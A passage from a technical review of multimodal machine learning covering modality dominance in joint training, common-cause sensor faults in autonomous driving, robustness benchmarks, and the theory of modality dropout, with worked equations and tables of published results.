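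The amount of training could also affect both quantities. SNLI-VE has 353,482 training examples, compared with 8,500 for Hateful Memes and 2,928 for IU-XRay. The SNLI-VE models made fewer passes through the data but still trained on many times more examples, which gave the weights of the joint and text-only models more opportunity to diverge. SNLI-VE also has the largest gaps, averaging 9.1 points, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for the other two datasets. Rescaling within model families does not remove this difference between datasets. Testing whether the angle causes the gaps requires changing the angle while leaving the rest of the model alone, as Sui and colleagues do with Geodesic Unlearning, a weight-editing method covered in a later section.

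Their own measurements are also a reason to look for the cause earlier in the network. At each stage, they measured how far each example's vector lay toward the wrong class, then compared the examples the model got wrong with those it got right. In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, the difference was 0.46 in the text features before they were mixed with the image branch, and 0.37 to 0.41 in the attention layers. Some difference is expected because difficult sentences look ambiguous at every stage, but the encoders themselves may also be worse after joint training.

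### How one modality comes to dominate training

The usual account of weak encoders starts with a single error signal that all of them share. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, set it out for a model that concatenates the encoders' outputs and passes them to one classifier. The gradient for the weights θₘ of modality m, which determines how training changes those weights, is a product of three terms:

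∂L/∂θₘ = (∂L/∂g) · (∂g/∂zₘ) · (∂zₘ/∂θₘ).

Here L is the loss, g the classifier's output, and zₘ the encoder's feature vector. The first term is the same for every encoder. With the standard classification loss, the size of this term for the correct class is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class.

A model trained on CREMA-D, a dataset of actors speaking with one of six emotions, starts by giving each emotion a probability of about 1/6, so the shared term is about 0.83 and both the audio and video encoders receive a strong signal. The audio encoder improves first because tone of voice is the easier clue. If audio alone then raises the probability of the correct emotion to 0.95 on a typical clip, the shared term drops to 0.05, about a seventeenth of its original size. The video encoder's signal shrinks as much as the audio encoder's, even though the video encoder has learned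 little. It still gets a strong signal from clips that the audio leads the model to misclassify, but there are fewer of these as training goes on.

Vo and colleagues tracked this with probes on the two encoders. In one run, both probes started at chance, but audio led by 12 percentage points after two passes through the data and by 31 at the end, when training accuracy was 95% for audio and 64% for video. The lead grew even though the run combined their method, which strengthens the video encoder's gradients, with an older one, OGM-GE, which weakens the audio encoder's.

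On new clips, though, the two methods together did help. Compared with ordinary joint training, the probe on the video encoder gained 9.4 points, the audio probe lost 0.8, and the whole model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 71.5%. The video probe's gain is better evidence of undertraining than a low probe score alone, because it shows that the video encoder could have learned more from the same data.

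But a weak encoder isn't always undertrained. The same treatment made almost no difference to the weaker encoders on two datasets for judging sentiment from text, voice and video. Vo and colleagues conclude that voice and video probably contain less information about sentiment in these datasets. The treatment was also weaker than intended, because the optimizer, Adam, rescales each gradient and canceled about two thirds of the boost.

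The clearest measurements of how joint training harms encoders come from *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (Du, Teng and colleagues, 2023). On VGG-Sound, a collection of video clips with 309 kinds of sound, an image encoder trained alone scored 23.2% in a probe. With each of five kinds of joint training, including two meant to balance the modalities, it scored between 13.3% and 17.7%. The audio encoder lost less, falling from 45.2% to between 40.0% and 44.0%. On a second dataset, the probe score of an encoder for movement between video frames fell from 75.0% to 7.7% under one fusion method.

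Du and colleagues call this "modality laziness". They argue that a network learns the most predictive features first, and stops learning once these are enough to fit the training examples. A single-input model can't use the other modality's easy features, so it has to learn more of its own. To test whether better encoders would help, they trained a joint model whose encoders also had to imitate separately trained ones. The image probe's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 24.4%, and the joint model's from 49.5% to 53.5%. Ordinary self-distillation, in which a model learns from another version of itself, reached only 49.9%, so imitation alone doesn't explain the gain.

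Theoretical work supports parts of this account. According to Vo and colleagues, *Modality Competition* (2022) proves that joint training can learn only a subset of the modalities in a simplified setting. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) finds that early training largely determines how well a network combines two similar inputs, such as the images from a stereo camera. One input's early lead can therefore persist even when neither input is more informative.

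The modality a model relies on most varies between models. In the transformers studied in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026), the modality used for pretraining became the primary one when a second was added later, but training on both from the start could make the other modality primary. Many vision-language models start from a language model trained on text, which gives text an advantage.

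### Dominance in driving

Object detectors for cars provided a striking example in 2024. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested detectors trained on cameras and LiDAR together. None of them worked with the LiDAR completely absent, so the researchers kept the points in a 90-degree wedge in front of the car and deleted the rest. To simulate camera failure, they set every pixel to zero. The scores are in mAP:

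| Detector | All sensors | Cameras lost | Most LiDAR points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 62.5 | 7.9 |
| TransFusion | 64.5 | 57.6 | 3.4 |

Losing most of the LiDAR points cut BEVFusion's score by 89% and TransFusion's by 95%, while losing the cameras cut those scores by 9% and 11%.

LiDAR measures distance directly, so some difference is unavoidable. But when Xie and colleagues trained and tested a version of BEVFusion on cameras alone, it scored 35.6, while the joint version scored 7.9 with the same cameras and some LiDAR points. The images therefore contained much more information than the joint version could use without full LiDAR input. Losing the cameras had a similar but smaller effect, as a LiDAR-only BEVFusion scored 64.7 and the joint version without cameras scored 62.5.

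These detectors are no longer new, but in 2026 Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in the standard version of BEVFusion. MambaFusion, which was trained with modality dropout, does much better without LiDAR, so combining the two sensors does not necessarily cause the weakness.

### Telling the causes apart

Dominance explains the driving results better than it explains those of Sui and colleagues. LiDAR is the stronger modality in the detectors, so losing it leaves the model with the undertrained one. In the text-and-image study, text was generally the stronger modality and was still available when the images were missing. The image encoder then had no input to process, so even if it was undertrained, it couldn't directly harm the results.

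Correcting the balance in training did not help there either. Sui and colleagues tried OGM-GE in nine settings, and it lowered the score without images in every one, by 0.5 to 8.1 points. It lowered the scores with images too, so it may have suited these models badly. But a more general reason for doubt, given in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026), is that balancing methods improve undertrained encoders without correcting how much a finished model depends on each modality.

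A joint model's performance can drop when an input is lost because the information is gone, because the placeholder is unfamiliar to the model, or because the model has learned to depend on the inputs together. Separating these causes helps because each requires a different experiment, but researchers often report their combined effect as a single gap.

Part of the drop comes from **lost information**, because some answers require the image and no training can change that. The J − T given above, which is the joint model's score on full inputs minus the text-only model's score, puts this part at 1.43 points. This is only an estimate, because better training might raise the text-only score.

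A model trained only on complete examples has never processed the blank image that replaces a missing one, and its later layers may respond badly to the values the blank produces. Suppose a model answers "yes" when t + v − 3 is above zero, where t comes from the text and v from the image. During training, v was usually close to 3, so the sign of t mostly decided the answer. A blank image gives v = 0, which lowers the total by about 3, so the model answers "no" to almost everything even though it processes the text as well as before. Setting v to 3 whenever the image is missing would fix this.

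To isolate this cause, one can freeze the model's weights and change only the placeholder, for example to the average image vector from the training data. Any improvement must then come from the placeholder. Sui and colleagues did something similar on A-OKVQA by giving the joint model photos that belonged to other questions. Real photos are familiar to the model, so if unfamiliarity were the main problem, accuracy should have been much higher with them than with a blank. Accuracy was 39.9% with the wrong photos and 38.9% with none, a difference well within the variation between runs. This is evidence against the placeholder as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive, because a wrong photo can also mislead the model. Averaging the model's predictions over many random photos for each question would reduce that problem.

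Joint training can produce a model that uses text properly only when it also has an image. Suppose that sentences containing the word "nobody" are usually false in some dataset. A text-only model will learn this clue because it has only the text to work with. A joint model can check the sentence against the photo, so it is less likely to learn the clue, and no placeholder for a missing image can supply it later. This may be why the shortfall was so large on SNLI-VE, where the wording is very informative.

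To test whether the fusion layers depend on the image, one can freeze the encoders and the placeholder and retrain only the layers after the encoders, using examples without images. If the score recovers, the text features were good enough and the later layers had relied on the image. If it doesn't, the text encoder is probably at fault, which one can check by using a probe to compare it with the encoder of a text-only model.

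No study here runs this full set of tests, but two recent ones offer partial evidence of dependence. *Lluna* (2026) examines systems that combine models already trained on one modality each. As inputs are lost, the combined system can become less accurate than one of the remaining models alone, even though that model's input hasn't changed. Because each model was already trained, undertrained encoders are an unlikely explanation, and the problem probably lies in how the system combines the models.

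Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *MER-DG*, found signs of dependence inside the encoders. They trained models to recognize actions from video and sound in some kitchens and tested them in others. In a quiet kitchen, the sound of chopping coincides closely with the movement of the knife, and a joint model can learn this coincidence instead of what chopping looks or sounds like by itself. For actions of the same kind, features from jointly trained encoders matched 19% to 22% less well between kitchens for video, and 14% to 29% less well for sound, than features from encoders trained alone. The features also varied along fewer directions, which could equally be a sign of undertraining. Both inputs were present in these tests, so the results show that the encoders specialized, but not how much accuracy the model would lose as a result if one input were missing.

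In a last experiment, Sui and colleagues retrained the cross-attention model on each SNLI-VE example with its image and again with a blank image, giving the blank version half the weight. Without images, its score rose from 66.35 to 79.92, close to the text-only model's 81.85. With images, it fell slightly, from 86.64 to 85.70. BLIP-2 recovered less without images, rising from 70.64 to 75.05, against 77.51 for its text-only counterpart. The retraining both made the blank image familiar and forced the model to predict from text alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. But it confirms that most of the cross-attention model's shortfall against the text-only model came from how it was trained and not from the missing image.

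## Sensor faults that strike several inputs at once

The tests in the last section removed one input and left the others intact. In real driving, one event often affects several sensors. Fog dims the camera image and scatters the LiDAR's laser pulses, and a knock to the roof can shift every sensor mounted there. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause fault.

Cars carry several sensors partly so that one can cover for another, but this works only if a good sensor usually remains when one fails. In the university slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen credit the nuclear industry with much of the early work on failures that share a cause, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975. A reactor has backup pumps, but a flood that disables a pump may disable its backup too.

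### How shared faults undo redundancy

Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each fail 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, both fail at once 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or one hour in every 10,000 of driving.

The beta-factor model adds shared faults to this calculation. According to ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, a fraction β of each component's failure rate comes from common causes, and the remaining 1 − β comes from random faults of its own. Splitting the time each sensor is out in the same way gives

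P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²,

where p is the fraction of time that each sensor is out. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, or eleven hours in 10,000, which is eleven times the figure for independent faults.

Almost all of this comes from the shared term, so a third sensor of the same reliability would hardly help. It would cut the time without any working sensor from 0.01% to 0.0001% if faults were independent, but only from 0.108% to 0.100% with β = 0.1. Shared causes matter even more, relative to independent faults, when the sensors are better. If each sensor failed only 0.1% of the time and β stayed the same, both would be out at once about a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

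The 10% here is an illustration, not a measurement from cars. Under the safety standard IEC 61508, engineers estimate β from a checklist about a system's design and operation. The model also assumes a shared fault disables every component in the group. This is too pessimistic for fog if the car also has radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves and still works well in fog. Other models, such as the alpha-factor model, give separate probabilities to events that disable one, two or three components.

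### Noise that sensors share

Sensors that are still working can share errors too. Suppose that two sensors measure the distance to the same car, that each has an error with variance v, and that the correlation between the errors is r. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors, the variance of their average is

Var((e₁ + e₂)/2) = (v + v + 2rv)/4 = v(1 + r)/2.

Averaging two sensors halves the error variance v if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 5%, to 0.95v, if the errors have a correlation of r = 0.9. If each sensor is typically off by 10 cm, the average is off by 7.1 cm when r = 0 and by 9.7 cm when r = 0.9. No other fixed weighting does better, because the two sensors are equally accurate.

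Adding more sensors of the same kind does little to fix this. The variance for n sensors is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which never drops below rv. At r = 0.9, even a hundred sensors would leave a typical error of 9.5 cm.

Shared errors are also hard to detect. The difference between the two measurements has variance 2v(1 − r), so their typical disagreement falls from 14.1 cm when r = 0 to 4.5 cm when r = 0.9. The sensors therefore agree most closely when the second one adds the least information.

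### Five kinds of sensor fault

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sorted the faults of cameras, LiDARs and radars into five categories by their cause. ("Exteroceptive" sensors measure the world outside the vehicle.) The table gives one example for each sensor:

| Category | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels leave fixed dots | An aging laser shortens the range | Failed antenna elements weaken the signal |
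| Environmental | Low sun washes out the image | Fog scatters the pulses | Reflections off nearby structures create "ghost" objects |
| Calibration | Software corrects lens distortion wrongly | A shifted mount displaces the whole point cloud | A tilted antenna puts every object at the wrong angle |
| Software | The stream freezes on an old frame | Lost data packets leave gaps in the scan | Slow processing delivers outdated positions |
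| Synergistic | Moisture enters through a cracked lens | A worn scanner and fog create shifting blind spots | Heat bends the housing and moves the ghost objects |

Synergistic faults are easy to confuse with common-cause faults. A synergistic fault combines several causes, which may all affect the same sensor. For example, a cracked lens with moisture inside ruins the camera image but doesn't affect the LiDAR. Common-cause faults affect several sensors through a single cause. Rain, snow and dust can degrade all three kinds of sensor, and vibration can shift any sensor's mount. Possenti and colleagues built their synergistic examples by combining single faults, so the category doesn't indicate how often such combinations occur on the road.

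The categories also matter for safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers conditions, such as fog, that exceed what a properly working sensor can handle. A cracked lens that fogs up falls between the two, so an analysis that follows only one standard could miss it.

### Sensors that look healthy but disagree

A miscalibrated camera can still produce sharp, well-exposed pictures, because the error is in the numbers that software uses to place the picture's contents on the same map as the LiDAR points. If a knock turns the camera sideways by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the software places an object 50 meters away about 0.87 meters (50 × tan 1°) to the side of its true position. BEVFusion joins camera and LiDAR features cell by cell, so it may then combine the camera features of a pedestrian with the LiDAR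 features of nearby empty road.

A timing fault has a similar effect. If the camera images arrive 0.1 seconds late, each one correctly shows an earlier moment, but an object approaching at 50 km/h is already 1.4 meters closer than the image shows. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, the error is 11 meters.

Checking image brightness or counting LiDAR points won't reveal a calibration fault or a software fault. Possenti and colleagues note that under a calibration fault each sensor "still appears healthy". They recommend comparing sensors to catch calibration faults, and checking timestamps and frame order to catch software faults. But when only two sensors disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. And if a bad clock delays both by the same amount, their readings agree but both show moving objects where they used to be.

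Possenti and colleagues argue that giving some of a model's features more weight than others cannot correct a spatial offset. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026), Mohan's summary of their own research, describes a model that gives unreliable camera features less weight. When rotation errors disturbed the calibration, it scored 4.5 to 12.6 points higher than two earlier models on panoptic quality, which measures how well a model labels a scene and separates its objects. Giving a misplaced camera less weight limits the harm, but the camera's features stay in the wrong place and the model loses some of the information in them.

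### What benchmarks test

Many robustness tests leave one of the model's sensors clean. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) describes a typical setup that corrupts all six cameras and leaves the LiDAR clean, or the reverse. Such a test can't show how a detector performs when both sensor types are degraded.

Other benchmarks remove several inputs but assume that they fail independently. Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, tested models that assign a category, such as road or vehicle, to every pixel. The models use a color image, a depth map, LiDAR and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. If each input fails with probability p, a particular combination with k of the n inputs missing has the probability

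pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

One of the benchmark's summary scores weights the result for each combination by this probability and adds up the weighted results. It leaves out the case where every input is missing. With four inputs and p = 0.1, that case has a probability of 0.01% if the inputs fail independently. If 10% of each input's faults affected all four at once, the probability would be about 1%.

An average can also hide the effect of shared faults. With all four inputs, CMNeXt, one of the models in the benchmark, has a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 66.3. This metric measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score drops to 51.0 without the color image, 22.9 without depth and 3.2 without both. At p = 0.1, the benchmark's formula gives an expected score of 60.4. If color and depth always fail together, as they might when one device supplies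 both, the expected score falls only to 60.0, but the model is nearly useless 10% of the time instead of 1%. Reporting how often a model falls below an acceptable score would reveal this difference.

An earlier benchmark, MapBench, did damage both sensors at once. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, used it to test models that draw detailed road maps, with lane dividers, crossings and road edges, from camera and LiDAR data. It includes 13 corruption types for joint models, and six of them affect both sensors. One of the six combines a camera crash, which removes two, four or five of the six camera views, with crosstalk, in which interference between sensors adds noisy LiDAR points. These are the mAP scores of two joint models, averaged over three severities:

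| Model | Clean | Camera crash | LiDAR crosstalk | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 62.5 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 22.7 |
| HIMap | 74.3 | 28.3 | 58.3 | 20.5 |

MapTR retains 63% of its clean score under the camera crash and 66% under crosstalk. If the two effects multiplied, it would retain 42% under both and score 26.0, but it scored 22.7. The same calculation gives 22.2 for HIMap, which scored 20.5. For both models, combining the single-fault results this way slightly overestimates the score under the double fault.

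Hao and colleagues conclude that joint models are consistently more robust than single-input models, even when both sensors are damaged. MapTR's results fit this conclusion. Its joint model scored 22.7 with both faults, while its camera-only version scored 15.0 under the crash and its LiDAR-only version scored 16.3 under crosstalk. But HIMap's joint model scored 20.5 with both faults, below the 26.7 that its LiDAR-only version scored under crosstalk, so a car with both faults would have done better using the LiDAR-only model.

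The simultaneous faults in these results have no obvious common cause, since a camera crash doesn't make laser interference more likely. An appendix also lists fog and motion blur, which affect both sensors, but the results tables cover only pairs of sensor failures.

*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) comes closer to a common-cause test by applying heavy fog, snow and motion blur to the camera and LiDAR together. Its detector scored best of those compared. *MambaFusion*'s detector beat RoboFusion by an average of 0.5 points in bad weather but scored 1.9 points lower in snow. The paper attributes the lower score to snow's effect on both sensors, but that can't fully explain the gap, because RoboFusion faced the same corruption.

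MultiCorrupt, another benchmark based on nuScenes, also tests misalignment. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) used it to compare standard BEVFusion with a version they trained on both sensors together, on LiDAR alone and on cameras alone. They report the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines mAP with measures of how accurately the detector estimates each object's position, size, orientation and motion.

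| Condition | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors, clean | 0.703 | 0.697 |
| LiDAR only | 0.536 | 0.696 |
| Spatial misalignment, highest severity | 0.424 | 0.441 |
| Temporal misalignment, highest severity | 0.468 | 0.471 |

The new training and fusion design almost eliminated the drop in score from missing cameras but did little to reduce the drop from misalignment. SB-BEVFusion scored far lower with two badly misaligned sensors than with no cameras. Even the mildest spatial misalignment lowered its score to 0.592. If the cameras are at fault, switching them off would work better than using them. But if the LiDAR has moved or its data are late, switching off the cameras leaves the car with only the faulty sensor.

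Severe fog lowered SB-BEVFusion's score further, to 0.357. Essl and colleagues label this corruption "camera fog", which suggests that the LiDAR data were clean. If so, foggy images lowered the score more than missing images did, and training with missing cameras did not teach the model to ignore foggy images.

### Why training rarely includes joint damage

Common training recipes leave out cases in which every sensor is impaired. In *CramNet*, Hwang, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2022) trained a detector that uses a camera and a radar. For each training example, they dropped one sensor with a probability of 0.2, choosing the camera or the radar with equal probability. The detector receives both sensors in 80% of the examples, radar alone in 10% and the camera alone in 10%, so it never loses both. The three conditions used to train SB-BEVFusion follow the same pattern.

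It makes sense not to drop both sensors at once, because the model would then have no evidence and could learn only how common each kind of object is. But these recipes also omit examples in which both sensors are present and both give poor data. The model may therefore learn that when one input is bad, the other is reliable, which is often false in snow.

CramNet's scores by weather are consistent with this concern. Its average precision in fog was 85.3, compared with 71.1 for a radar-only version, but in snow it scored 8.9 and the radar-only version scored 15.8. A camera-only version scored 0.1 in snow, although on a somewhat different set of labels. Adding a nearly useless camera to a radar that was already performing poorly therefore made the results worse. This isn't a clean test of the dropout rule, though, because the training data already contained real bad weather.

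Dropping each sensor independently produces some joint losses, but in unrealistic proportions. If a camera, a LiDAR and a radar each have a drop rate of 0.2, 3.2% of the examples lose the camera and LiDAR but keep the radar, and another 3.2% lose the camera and radar but keep the LiDAR. In fog, the first combination is much more likely than the second. Neither combination trains the model to use a dim image together with a sparse point cloud.

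### Sampling faults by their cause

A more realistic fault sampler would first draw an event, such as fog or a clock error, and then work out the damage to each sensor. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) provide a useful structure for this in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. They studied software failures in digital control systems and adapted the beta-factor model so that one component can belong to several groups, each with its own shared cause. In a car, the camera and LiDAR could form a fog group, sensors that share a clock could form a timing group, and sensors on one bracket could form a vibration group.

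Sensor m is then free of faults only if it has none of its own and no event strikes any of its groups. If these are independent of one another,

P(m has no fault) = (1 − qₘ) · ∏ (1 − q_g),

where qₘ is the probability of a fault in that sensor alone, q_g is the probability of an event in group g, and the product runs over every group that contains m.

The sampler should also draw the strength of each event only once and use it to compute the damage to every affected sensor. For fog, it could draw the visibility V, the distance at which contrast falls to 2%. Possenti and colleagues use the relation σ = 3.912/V, where σ measures how quickly the fog absorbs and scatters light. An object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−σd) of its contrast in a camera image. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so the LiDAR receives only e^(−2σd) of its clear-air signal. With a visibility of 100 meters, an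 object 50 meters away keeps 14% of its contrast in the camera image and returns 2% of its clear-air LiDAR signal.

Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit that could supply many of the parts needed to simulate such faults. It contains 94 routines for damaging recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. Most offer four severities. The toolkit can also keep a fault active over consecutive frames, which is more realistic than choosing new weather for every frame. However, it handles each sensor's data separately and puts at most one fault in a frame. A user could schedule fog for the same frames in the camera and LiDAR data but would still have to match its strength. Nobody has yet calibrated the severities against real damaged sensors, so "severe" fog may be much thinner for the camera than for the LiDAR.

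To find out whether simulating shared causes improves training, researchers could train two copies of a detector, one with independent faults and one with shared faults, and test both on recordings of real fog and snow. Each sensor's overall fault rate should be the same for both copies, so that any difference in the results would come from how the faults coincide rather than how many there are. For example, if each of two sensors has a fault in 10% of the training examples, independent sampling damages both in 1% of the examples. A shared event with a probability of 2% would raise this to about 2.7% if the researchers lowered the separate fault rates to keep each sensor at 10%.

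### When no sensor has the evidence

No training method can recover information that is absent from every input. Let y be the true scene, x̃ the damaged inputs and f(x̃) the result of any computation on them. If I(a; b) is the information that b carries about a, then

I(y; f(x̃)) ≤ I(y; x̃).

This is the data processing inequality. If fog removes every trace of a pedestrian from the camera, LiDAR and radar data, the right side is zero for that pedestrian, so the left side must be zero too. The limit also applies to methods that repair features before fusion, as in *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026), and to methods that route inputs to specialized sub-networks. A model can still use general knowledge, such as that pedestrians are common at crossings, but it can't determine whether one is there now.

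Misaligned and late data are easier to correct because they still contain the needed information. If software can estimate how far a camera has turned or how late its images are, it can correct much of the error. A system can also use earlier frames and stored maps as inputs, so it may retain the position of a pedestrian it detected before the fog thickened. That information soon goes out of date, since a car at 50 km/h covers 14 meters every second. Without fresh data, the safest response is to slow down or stop.

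## How modality dropout works and why it helps

Training can prepare a model to rely on any useful input that survives a fault. The simplest way is modality dropout, which removes whole modalities at random from the training examples but leaves the correct answers unchanged. In *ModDrop*, Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) developed an early version for a network that recognizes gestures from video, body movement and sound, and worked out mathematically why it should help.

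### The algorithm

For a model with K modalities, one training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a training example.
2. For each modality, draw a random bit that is 1 (keep) with probability p and 0 (drop) with probability 1 − p, the drop rate.
3. If every bit is 0, restore one modality or draw again. Some versions skip this step.
4. Replace each dropped modality with its placeholder, usually zeros.
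5. Compute the model's prediction and its error, using the same correct answer as for the complete example.
6. Update the weights to reduce that error.

After training, the random dropping stops. If an input then goes missing in use, the software inserts the same placeholder.

In *When More Modalities Hurt*, Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way to identify which part of a truck's engine is faulty. Its inputs are a technician's written complaint, sensor readings and the fault codes stored by the truck's computer. With a drop rate of 0.2, the bits keep all three inputs 51.2% of the time, two of them 38.4% of the time and one 9.6% of the time. In the remaining 0.8% of cases the bits drop everything, so the researchers restore the text, the most informative input. The researchers draw the bits once per batch of 32 examples, while Neverova and colleagues draw them for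 each example. The average effect is the same, but drawing by batch makes the updates noisier because each one comes from a single combination of inputs.

Other versions directly choose which combination of modalities to keep. In *Training Strategies for Modality Dropout Resilient Multi-Modal Target Speaker Extraction* (2025), a model isolates one person's voice from a mixed recording using audio and video cues about that person. In training, it receives both cues, only the audio cue, or only the video cue, each with a probability of one third, so it never loses both.

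Modality dropout can happen before or after the encoders. *LRMM* (Wang, Niepert and Li, 2018), which predicts how shoppers will rate a product, applies it at the input layer, while Zafar and colleagues apply it to the encoders' outputs. An encoder that receives zeros as input still produces an output, and its weights still change. If zeros replace its output instead, the encoder receives no training signal in that step, so any benefit goes to the remaining encoders and the layers that combine their outputs. Replacing the output also means that the software can skip the encoder when its input is missing in use.

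### A loss for every combination of inputs

Ordinary joint training measures the model's error only on complete inputs, so it puts no limit on how badly the model does without one of them. Neverova and colleagues wanted to minimize the error on every combination at once:

L_total = Σ L_S, summed over all 2ᴷ subsets S of the K modalities,

where L_S is the loss when the model receives only the modalities in S. They also add a standard penalty on large weights. The sum includes the empty subset, from which a model can learn only how common each answer is.

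With four modalities, computing this sum would take 16 predictions for every example. Modality dropout computes one randomly chosen term per step instead. Over many steps, the average loss is

E[loss] = Σ p^|S| (1 − p)^(K − |S|) L_S,

where |S| is the number of modalities in S. At p = 0.5, every subset has the same weight, as in the sum above. But Neverova and colleagues used a drop rate of 10%. With four modalities, the complete input then gets 65.6% of the weight, each subset with one modality missing gets 7.3%, and each subset with three missing gets only 0.09%. In practice, their method therefore trains mostly on complete inputs.

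Sui and colleagues used a small case of the same loss in their retraining experiment on SNLI-VE. They added half-weight copies of the examples with a blank image, which has the same average effect as dropping the image from a third of the examples.

### The linear case

For a linear model, one can calculate the effect of dropping exactly. Let sₖ be the contribution of modality k, which is the weighted sum of its features, and let δₖ be its keep-or-drop bit. With zeros as placeholders, the prediction is

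ŷ = δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + … + δ_K s_K.

Each bit has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the prediction has the mean p·Σsₖ. Because the bits are independent, its variance is p(1 − p)·Σsₖ². The expected squared error of a random prediction equals the squared error of its mean plus its variance, which gives

E[(y − ŷ)²] = (y − p·Σsₖ)² + p(1 − p)·Σsₖ².

The sum of squares penalizes relying heavily on one modality. For a given total contribution, the sum of squares is smallest when all modalities contribute equally. For example, contributions of 1 and 0 give a sum of squares of 1, while contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5.

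In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) derived the same formula for ordinary dropout, which removes single features. Baldi and Sadowski reached it through the gradients in *Understanding Dropout* and pointed out that p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. The effect on a trained model need not peak there, because the model can offset frequent dropping with larger weights. If tₖ = p·sₖ is the average contribution of modality k, the penalty becomes ((1 − p)/p)·Σtₖ², which grows as p falls.

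Ordinary dropout penalizes the square of each feature's contribution to the prediction, while modality dropout penalizes the square of a whole modality's contribution. Suppose that a photo has 1,000 features and that each contributes 0.001, for a total of 1. The squares of the individual contributions add up to only 0.001, whereas the square of the total is 1. Ordinary dropout therefore does little to stop a model from relying entirely on the photo if that reliance is spread over many features.

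### Two identical inputs

Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the same car without error, so both readings equal the true distance x. A linear model with weights a and b predicts ax + bx. Without dropout, any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly, including a = 1 and b = 0. With those weights, the model predicts a distance of zero if the first sensor fails and reads zero, even though the second still reads x.

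With dropout, the expected squared error divided by x² is

(1 − p(a + b))² + p(1 − p)(a² + b²).

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives (1 − p)a = 1 − p(a + b). The equation for b has the same right side, so a and b must be equal, and solving for them gives

a = b = 1/(1 + p).

At p = 0.5, each weight is 2/3. The table compares this solution with two others:

| Weights | Prediction with both sensors | With only the first | With only the second | Expected squared error at p = 0.5 |
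|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | x | x | 0 | 0.50x² |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | x | 0.50x | 0.50x | 0.38x² |
| 2/3 and 2/3 | 1.33x | 0.67x | 0.67x | 0.33x² |

With dropout, the model no longer ignores a working sensor, which was its worst failure. But its predictions are a third too high when both sensors work and a third too low when only one does. Excluding the case where both sensors fail wouldn't change the weights, because the prediction in that case is zero whatever the weights are.

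Ordinary dropout normally corrects the weights after training by multiplying them by p. Here that would reduce each weight to 1/3, and the prediction would be a third too low even with both sensors.

### Why the model needs to know what is missing

The correct rule for the two sensors is to average the available readings. Each working sensor then has a weight of 1/2 if the other is working and 1 if it is not. A fixed linear rule can't do this because its weights don't change when a sensor fails.

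*A primer on linear classification with missing data* (2024) shows that, in a linear model, a fixed placeholder for a missing feature only adds a constant to the result and leaves the weights on the other features unchanged. Filling in the average distance would make the errors smaller than filling in zero, but the model would still give the remaining sensor too little weight.

Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues (2020) showed in *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* that when any of d features can be missing, the best predictor may need a separate rule for each of the 2ᵈ combinations of present and missing features, even if the answer is a linear function of the complete data plus noise. When each rule is linear, the full set has 2ᵈ⁻¹(d + 2) coefficients, or 8 for two features and 6,144 for ten. Multimodal models have an easier task because features disappear in blocks.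 Four modalities have only 16 combinations of present and missing modalities, however many features each one has.

Le Morvan and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, a network with one hidden layer can learn all these rules. It needs enough hidden units and a mask, which is a list of bits that marks the missing features. For the two sensors, two hidden units are enough:

ŷ = x₁/2 + x₂/2 + max(0, x₁/2 − Cδ₂) + max(0, x₂/2 − Cδ₁).

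Here δ₁ and δ₂ are 1 for a working sensor and 0 for a missing one, a missing reading is zero, and C is larger than any possible reading. If both sensors work, subtracting C makes both hidden units zero, so the prediction is the average. If the first sensor fails, δ₁ is 0, so the last unit adds another x₂/2 and the prediction is x₂. The network is correct whether both sensors work or only one does, so the linear model caused the compromise in the table, not dropout.

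Deep networks can often do without an explicit mask, because a block of zeros in place of a photo's features clearly signals that the photo is missing. But zeros can be ambiguous. If a truck has no fault codes, its input is a list of zeros, which would look the same as a missing list. Zeroing the encoder's output instead, as Zafar and colleagues do, should avoid this confusion, because an encoder generally turns an empty list into a nonzero vector.

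### Lopsided reliance in deep networks

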